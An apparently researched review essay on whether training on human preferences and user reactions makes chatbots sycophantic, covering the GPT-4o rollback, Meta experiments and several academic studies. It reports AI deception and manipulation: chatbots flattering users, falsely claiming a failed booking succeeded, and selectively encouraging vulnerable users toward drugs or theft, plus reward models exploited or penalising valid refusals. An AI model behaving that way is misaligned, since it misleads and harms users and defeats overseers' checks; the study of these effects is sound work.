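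Outside researchers have shown that published rules are enough for an audit. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took 118 statements from rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test questions for each statement, for a total of 2,360, and 16 models answered them. For the main result, each company's model answered the questions about that company's rules and then judged whether its own answers complied. Ahmed and colleagues regard this as a minimum standard, since a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when the model itself is the judge. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%, although Google's rules were written in 2022 for an earlier chatbot called Sparrow.

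The audit also exposed a problem in the rules. Under OpenAI's statement on imminent harm, the assistant should offer a disclaimer and only generic advice in a dangerous situation, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the statement's wording, which the judges applied too literally. They found the problem by reading answers and rules, without access to any feedback data.

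Another advantage of behaviour is that outsiders can check it themselves. If a company released a feedback dataset, researchers would struggle to confirm that it was complete. Shen and colleagues explain that statistical methods can help show whether a model was trained on a given piece of data, but that it is very hard to show that nothing has been left out without knowing what to look for. They also cite the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people find the large amount of information from mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. NTIA accepts that researchers may need only a system's inputs and outputs to answer some questions, such as whether it discriminates unlawfully.

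### Four questions that divide them

Few people on any side have written down what they expect research to find, but their arguments imply different answers to four questions. Evidence could change some minds.

1. How strongly does feedback shape behaviour? People who want the data opened expect changes in feedback to produce large changes in behaviour that researchers can trace. People who would restrict it should expect the same, because comparisons that had little effect would hardly be worth stealing. Those who prefer to test the model expect feedback to be so mixed up with other training that its separate effect is small or hard to find, and to matter less as companies rely more on written rules and AI feedback.

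2. Does it matter who gives the feedback? The case for openness predicts that different groups of annotators would produce noticeably different models, and that some users would be worse off as a result. The case for testing predicts that clear rules would remove most of the difference, at least where the rules settle what a good answer is. Supporters of restriction could accept either result. If the source does matter, they would expect companies to be able to deal with it by recruiting more widely and publishing summary statistics.

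3. Does the data reveal anything that tests of the finished model miss? Supporters of openness expect researchers to find faults in the data before users run into them, and to find causes that no amount of testing would uncover. Supporters of testing expect good tests to catch the same harmful behaviour about as early, with the data useful mainly for explaining it afterwards. Those who favour restriction expect that a company's own staff, or a few vetted auditors, could find most of what matters.

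4. What would access cost? Here supporters of restriction make the strongest prediction: even careful releases would lead to people being identified, work being copied and models being attacked. Supporters of openness expect the harm to be small for much of the data, and manageable through private disclosure for the rest. People who prefer testing don't need the cost to be high, because they expect so little benefit that even a modest cost would outweigh it.

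The first two questions matter much less if the answer to the third is that tests of the finished model catch every problem the feedback causes. Even if feedback shaped behaviour strongly and annotators differed a great deal, researchers would then have little need for the data except to explain what they had found. If the data does reveal more than the tests, the decision depends on how much of users' privacy, or a company's investment, a better understanding of the model is worth. Evidence can narrow that disagreement without ending it, because people who accept the same findings may still weigh these interests differently.

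## Does human feedback teach models to agree with users?

Sycophancy is a good test of how strongly feedback shapes behaviour, because few developers would teach it on purpose. They might still teach it by accident if people tend to choose answers that agree with them. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score agreement highly, and the language model would learn to agree.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found early evidence that human feedback teaches models to agree with users. They tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. LLaMA 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

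To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A simple statistical model then used these features to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on comparisons not used to fit it, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best, and people also tended to favour truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

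"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements. The test covered 266 common misconceptions and compared corrections with persuasive answers that endorsed the mistake. The persuasive answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe because the persuasive answers were the best of 4,096 attempts.

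Using this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback became more biased towards arguments users liked, and the model repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of users' mistakes and agreed with fewer of their wrong suggestions. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues concluded only that sycophancy was "likely driven in part by human preference judgments".

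### How training can enlarge a small preference

Shapira and colleagues work out when that would happen by applying their covariance theorem to agreement. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with it and 0 for an answer that corrects it. The theorem then reads

new share of agreeing answers − old share = Cov(A, e^(β × r)) ÷ Z

where r is the answer's reward and e^(β × r) is its weight. If p is the old share, m₁ the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of the correcting ones, the theorem gives

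new share = p × m₁ ÷ (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and raters shown one agreeing and one correcting answer choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that preference implies a reward gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405. For simplicity, every correcting answer gets a reward of 0 and every agreeing answer gets 0.405. At β = 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of 1.5 and a correcting answer a weight of 1, so the share of agreeing answers becomes 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.8), or about 27%. At β = 4, the weight of an agreeing answer is 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, and the share rises to 56%, even though raters preferred the correcting answer 40% of the time.

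The starting model matters as much as the raters do. The table applies the same 60% preference to three starting models.

| Agreeing answers before training | At β = 1 | At β = 2 | At β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 84% |

Real answers of each kind earn a range of rewards, and at small β only the averages matter. The difference between them is the mean reward gap:

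mean reward gap = average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers

Shapira and colleagues trace this gap back to people's choices. Only mixed pairs, which have one agreeing and one correcting answer, can show which kind people prefer. The bias statistic, B, is the average, over all possible mixed pairs, of the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer (the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing). B equals the mean reward gap if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Otherwise, B can be positive even when the fitted reward model favours correction.

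B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, because it averages log-odds rather than win rates. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so dangerous that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the dangerous answer's log-odds are so low that B is about −0.09, and very gentle training would reduce agreement.

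Stronger training would increase agreement, though. At β = 4, the dangerous answers have almost disappeared, the other agreeing answers have become much more common, and agreement has risen from 20% to 53%. A developer who checked only the average rewards would have expected agreement to fall.

If a reward gap makes the model agree more, a developer can subtract that gap from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the 60% example, subtracting 0.405 would hold agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty keeps agreement from rising while leaving the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. But this requires a detector for agreement during training, which is difficult because users often imply a belief without stating it. The language model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

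### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models that had learned from human comparisons. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests and, for each prompt, instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user's mistaken view and 64 correcting it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had nearly twenty times as many parameters as the smallest.

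These rewards also predicted behaviour. The researchers used a separate model to generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the rewards favoured agreement, and more likely to correct the user on the other prompts. They also found that one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

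The measurement has weaknesses. The instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the reward models may have been responding to that. Some prompts also contain no real mistake, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The average rewards favoured correction on 60–70% of prompts, so gentle training should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

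Shapira and colleagues also conjecture about where the bias comes from. Raters may find a supportive answer more pleasant, even when they don't share the user's belief. They may also choose the answer that matches their own belief. If they do, Schulman would be right to doubt letting people judge replies to their own prompts, and their ratings should produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent raters. Shapira and colleagues don't test this prediction.

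Using independent raters wouldn't entirely remove the problem. In the misconceptions experiment, Sharma and colleagues also showed pairs of answers to crowdworkers who had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. The crowdworkers usually preferred the answer that corrected the misconception, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

### How often people choose agreement

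*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the idea that people generally reward flattery. Because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, the study used an AI grader that first assessed the user's claim and then placed the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader flagged agreement as inappropriate only if the claim called for some correction. Its verdicts matched those of a majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test cases.

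They applied the grader to nearly 42,000 examples from three datasets and compared the answers people chose with the ones they rejected.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

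People favoured agreeable answers, but often where agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, the gap in favour of agreement was about 14% in both HH-RLHF and Arena. The datasets diverged where the user was wrong, with gaps on invalid moral or interpersonal claims of +23.4% in Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. Higher stakes for the user had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

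The preference for agreement is much weaker when only inappropriate agreement is counted. Chosen answers were 2.3 percentage points more likely than rejected ones to contain it in HH-RLHF, 2.0 points in Arena and 0.1 points in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of unjustified correction.

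It is unclear why Community Alignment comes out so well. Its annotators came from five countries, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its focus on values may have led annotators to judge differently from Arena voters, who may simply pick the answer they like. Arena also usually pairs answers from two different models, so an agreeable answer may win because its model is better in some other way. Three of the study's authors helped create Community Alignment, although the study's code is public for others to check.

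The grader is another source of uncertainty. When the researchers repeated the analysis with two other AI graders, the overall agreeability gaps stayed positive in all three datasets. But on the HH-RLHF and Arena answers that all three graded, the share flagged as inappropriate agreement ranged from 31% to 42% depending on the grader, and any two graders gave the same verdict only 71–78% of the time. If grading errors are equally common among chosen and rejected answers, they make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

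### Why a weak signal can still matter

These findings can be reconciled. The gap is only two percentage points because it counts every comparison, including the 80% or more in which both answers received the same verdict. Those pairs provide little evidence about whether people prefer inappropriate agreement. In HH-RLHF, when only one answer agreed inappropriately, people chose that answer 58% of the time, close to the 60% in the worked example.

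The next table shows the same calculation with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures, again assuming that 20% of the starting model's answers agree inappropriately and that β = 4.

| Dataset | Gap in inappropriate agreement | How often people chose it when only one answer had it | What 20% becomes at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +2.3 points | 58% | 47% |
| Arena | +2.0 points | 55% | 37% |
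| Community Alignment | +0.1 points | 50% | 21% |

The last column is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it treats all prompts alike, assumes that agreement was the only relevant difference between the answers, and depends heavily on β. But it shows that a signal most people would call weak could more than double the rate of a behaviour, and that whether this happens could depend on the choice of dataset.

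Averages can also hide large changes. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time on 35% of prompts and 40% of the time on the rest, which is roughly in line with the proportions that Shapira and colleagues found. With the same starting model and β = 4, average agreement rises only from 20% to 23%, but it rises to 56% on the first group of prompts and falls to 5% on the others. A test that reported only the average would miss this, but users who often write the first kind of prompt would notice a much more sycophantic model.

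A reward model can also learn to favour agreement from choices people made for good reasons. If users in a dataset are mostly right, people will mostly choose answers that agree with the user because those answers are correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model may still learn a general link between agreement and reward, and apply it to users who are wrong. Removing every comparison in which someone preferred flattery wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the reward model would also need enough examples of people choosing a correction.

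None of this establishes that training on human feedback has made a particular chatbot sycophantic. Sycophancy can increase suddenly, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but a company usually changes several things at once, which makes the cause hard to isolate. The calculation shows that the small gaps in the Meta study don't rule out feedback as a cause.

### Agreement before feedback begins

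Models often agree with users before they have been trained on any preference comparisons. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose makers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores after the initial training on text, after training to imitate example answers (which produces the starting model for RLHF), and after training on preference comparisons.

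| Test | SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) | Tülu 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Is too gentle or uncritical when giving personal advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

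Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In every case, the starting model already had at least 92% of its final score. That percentage slightly overstates the starting model's share on the opinion test, where a model that chose sides at random would score 50. Measured from 50, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later excess agreement before preference training. Even so, imitation training made a bigger difference than preference training on most of these tests.

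Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with agreeing, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In the preference data for all three models, chosen answers activated it more than rejected ones did, which fits the weak signal in the Meta study. But the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference comparisons, and the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly consisted of example answers.

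This is good evidence that the preference stage isn't the only source of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause. Other companies' chatbots wrote many of the example answers, and those chatbots had been trained on preferences. A small open model may therefore have copied habits that a larger one learned from people. Open projects also often use AI feedback in place of human choices, so the preference stage may have involved little human judgement. The evidence is also limited to three small models.

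The results also depend on what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways of measuring it, including giving the model a user's biography and, separately, asking the model whether it is sure. None of the studies reviewed in the paper asked people whether the answers seemed sycophantic.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been using the word "sycophancy" for two different behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families. In one set-up, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and in the other, the user objected after the model had answered. They read the probability the model gave each option, so they could measure how far the user's claim influenced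 the model even when its answer stayed the same.

All the models, including those trained only on text, gave some weight to a claim in the prompt. A professor's opinion moved them more than the opinion of a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking, but also made the models favour their own answers much more strongly. If a claim reduces the lead of a model's preferred answer by 2 points of log-odds, the model switches when the lead was 1 point but not when it was 3. Later training may therefore make a model change its answer less often without reducing the weight it gives the user's opinion.

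When a user responded to a correct answer with just "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models that had only been pretrained on text mostly kept their answer. Every version with further training gave in more often than its pretrained predecessor, even on questions where both had been equally sure. The increase began when models were trained to imitate example responses. Training on preferences then made models give in more often in the OLMo 2 family and less often in the Tülu 3 family.

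Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that their text-only models gave up correct answers very often. This may be because their simulated user offered reasons and citations as well as bare objections, and because their text-only models often produced garbled replies that were hard to judge. Yao and colleagues excluded one model because it stopped giving usable answers in the second turn. Both studies still found plenty of sycophancy before the preference stage and no consistent change during it.

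All of this is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, under which preferences can make a starting model agree with users either more or less. A developer who wants a less sycophantic model therefore has to look at the example answers as well as the comparisons.

### Agreement without human judges

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help, because the judge's instructions can favour agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write the judge's scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Although the request didn't mention sycophancy, the rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

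The researchers then trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on an AI judge's scores. For each value, they trained one copy with rules that emphasised it and another with rules that emphasised its opposite. The copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests, compared with 36.93% for their counterparts, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. In all 20 pairs, the copy trained on the value agreed inappropriately more often. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, and was still growing when training stopped.

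The researchers chose these values because they expected them to encourage agreement. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, some increased sycophancy and others, such as "realistic expectations", reduced it. The experiment shows that an AI judge can teach sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice. It also weakens the case for AI feedback as a remedy for sycophancy, a case that Shapira and colleagues think their own results support. Still, anyone reading the rules could spot the sentence about social harmony.

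A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. Many chatbots now keep a profile of the user and add it to the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages in which invented users made claims that called for caution or correction. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding another person's profile instead had little effect. The increase over the original rate was 2.42 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics came between the user's profile and the message.

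Real users reveal themselves less clearly than these invented ones, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. None of the models tested is a current leader. The 6.97 points also can't be compared directly with the 2.95 points from the AI judges, because the first is a difference between prompts and the second is a difference between training methods. A model may also have learned from feedback how to respond to a profile. Still, a company that finds its chatbot flattering users has reason to check what it adds to the prompt before attributing the problem to its annotators.

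### An experiment that would settle it

The Meta study measured people's choices but didn't train a model on them. Yang and colleagues compared models before and after training but didn't vary the training data. A better test would vary only the relationship between agreement and choice in that data, then measure how the model's behaviour changes.

Researchers could test whether human feedback teaches models to agree with users by training three copies of the same model on a set of human comparisons, including many in which the user is wrong. The first copy would train on the original data. The second would train on the same data, reweighted so that inappropriate agreement no longer improved an answer's chance of winning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this kind of reweighting, though as a remedy rather than a test. The third would train on the data with equally large but random changes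 in weight, because any reweighting might affect the result.

If the first and third copies became more sycophantic and the second didn't, the preference for agreement in the data would be the cause. If all three became equally sycophantic, the cause would have to be something else, such as a general preference for a warm tone. If none of them did, the signal would be too weak to matter at that strength of training. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several values of β and with starting models that differ in how often they agree with users. They should also report results separately for different kinds of prompt, since an average could hide changes in opposite directions, and check that the second copy hadn't started to contradict users who were right.

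The same design could test the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. Researchers would have each prompt's writer and an independent rater choose between the same two answers, then train a separate copy of the model on each set of choices. The answers in each pair should be similar in length and tone, to avoid the style problem in Shapira and colleagues' tests.

Apart from collecting the new ratings, a university group could do all this with HH-RLHF, the Arena votes and a small open model. The result would show whether public feedback data makes a small model sycophantic. To find out whether a company's feedback made its chatbot sycophantic, someone would have to repeat the experiment with the company's own comparisons and starting model.

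## What happens when user reactions become a training signal

In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The update also included other changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Experiments at Meta and with simulated users come closer to isolating the effect of such feedback.

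### The GPT-4o update

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI builds an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like it, and the weight on each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update included fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

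OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A new signal can weaken that check without outweighing the primary signal. In an invented example, 20% of a starting model's answers are flattering, the primary signal scores them 0.4 points below frank answers, and user reactions score them 0.6 points above. Under the reweighting formula at β = 4, training on the primary signal alone cuts the share of flattering answers to 5%. If reactions get 30% of the weight, flattering answers still score slightly lower overall, but their share is 14%, almost three times as high. At equal weights it is 27%.

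Before release, OpenAI ran the update through fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

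Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if those discussions never became part of the formal review.

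OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". Users' immediate approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release. People who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably also favour the flattering model in an A/B test, so the test was poorly suited to catching a mistake in the reward.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd praise from ChatGPT. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

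OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight. In the longer post, it added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and could block a launch over a model's personality even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to take testers' impressions more seriously, let some users try certain updates early, and publish known limitations. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, which is the subject of at least 13 lawsuits, and says its successor, GPT-5, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

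It is still unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Employees who examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI was more cautious in public, saying that each change had looked beneficial on its own and may have contributed once combined with the others. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman described as too sycophantic. If the ratings reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic.

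It is unclear whether OpenAI had used the ratings this way before. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that it apparently hadn't, after collecting them for years (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's). But OpenAI's first post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so it may have used them earlier in some other form.

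OpenAI could have separated the effects of the three changes it named by training eight models, one for each combination. It reports no such comparison in either post.

### How reactions differ from paid comparisons

A paid annotator judges every pair in a batch, but few users react to a chatbot's messages at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding a message. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they provide little evidence of how people would rate, for example, an answer about tax.

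The mix of positive and negative reactions also varies with what people are doing. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this in Meta's role-playing chatbots, where the mix differs greatly between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can then predict reactions from the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the answer.

Users also react in the moment. They may ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows, which teaches a reward model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. They also often react as they say goodbye, when the chatbot tends to flatter them most. Nie and colleagues think this timing reproduces the sycophancy problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

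Finally, users, unlike annotators, aren't given guidelines on what to value. Annotators can be told that refusing a dangerous request is correct, but the user who made the request may still be annoyed. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, and that removing such cases from the training data with a simple safety filter barely helped. *WildReward* (2026) describes the same pattern in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models.

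The lack of a second answer to compare seems to matter less. Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model to predict whether that answer had won. It was only about 3% less accurate than a model trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. But the labels came from annotators who had seen both answers, so the experiment tests the format of user reactions, in which each label applies to a single answer, and not their quality.

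### A live experiment at Meta

Han and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence of how training on user reactions changes a product. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned Meta AI users.

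| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often users gave hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score from a separate reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the experiment shows that user reactions can change a deployed chatbot's behaviour. The model's answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

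The farewells show how a chatbot can learn a behaviour from an incidental correlation in its training data. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this association, which led the chatbot to learn to say goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes answered a string of gibberish messages with repeated farewells.

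The 28% increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues assigned users to versions at random but calculated statistical significance as if every prompt were independent. A few enthusiastic users could have given many of the hearts, so the true margins of error are probably wider than reported. This makes the 9.7% increase less certain, because it only just passed the usual threshold for significance, but it matters little for the 28% increase, which was highly significant.

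The paper describes drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. The difference of 0.25 points between the first and last versions implies that annotators would prefer the first version's answer about 56% of the time. This loss is modest, but not negligible for a product that answers millions of questions.

The paper doesn't report a test of sycophancy, so the experiment can't confirm that hearts would cause the kind of flattery seen in GPT-4o. They might, though, because the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and scored warm, encouraging messages highly. It also predicted live reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues suggest using it to screen new versions, but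 only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### Learning which users to flatter

Users reveal a great deal about themselves to a model, which paid annotators usually don't, and a model could learn to treat users differently based on what they reveal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users mostly played by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained another copy of that model on the simulated ratings using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only ratings of individual responses, not paired comparisons. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings.

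In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described temptations such as drug use or theft and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. In both settings, the chatbot gave safe answers at first but learned the harmful ones within a few rounds of training.

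The most important result came from a version of the second setting in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the other 98% preferred responsible advice. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and appropriate advice to almost everyone else. In the main experiment, the descriptions of users indicated whether they were easily led or independent, but the model still learned to distinguish the groups when Williams and colleagues removed that cue.

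They then tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety data, including HH-RLHF, into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little.
- They had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked everywhere. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of their trips. The filter found this harder to detect.

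Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed much of the problem. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users had rewarded harm, the scores didn't differ at all. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place. The test questions didn't resemble the conversations in which the model had learned to misbehave.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm. Their experiment therefore shows what training might do if such users exist, but not how common they are. They also concede that another of their settings, in which users enjoy the harmful activity the chatbot recommended and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. Similar behaviour did appear in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

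Real ratings provide some evidence that such users exist. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. They looked for ones that might leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed Claude a moral judgement or personal decision. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

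The ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But they were well below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a message Claude had written. Those users often expressed regret. An immediate rating may therefore reflect harm only if the user has already noticed it.

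This comparison doesn't show that people preferred the worrying answers, because nobody saw an alternative and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite the worrying behaviour, they used the model to choose the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen answers were about as likely to show that behaviour as answers picked without the model. So a company's own reward model may not have the bias that raw ratings suggest, but it may not correct the behaviour either.

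### Training on real conversations

Nie and colleagues describe how Meta improved its role-playing chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased users' engagement in week-long A/B tests. Paid annotators provided the main reward, but the team also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written complaints and whether a user would reply within ten minutes. In the end it used only the predictions of replies and thumbs-up, and only to help choose example answers for the chatbot to imitate.

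One reason for this caution was the failure of the twelfth version. A reward model trained on real users' conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. A reward model trained on internal conversations had scored the new answers higher only 43.7% of the time. Training had raised the chatbot's scores from one reward model without making it more appealing to people. The team now tries to keep the first model's rate below 65%. The paper doesn't say how much user reactions contributed to the failure, so the failure is weaker evidence about their effects than the experiment with hearts.

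Other work has had better results training on what users write. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained no ratings. All four improved on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and general chat, and none got worse on any of them. But none of those tests measures sycophancy, and GPT-4o's update had also done well on most of the tests OpenAI ran. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which also examined WildChat, describes users' follow-up messages as useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

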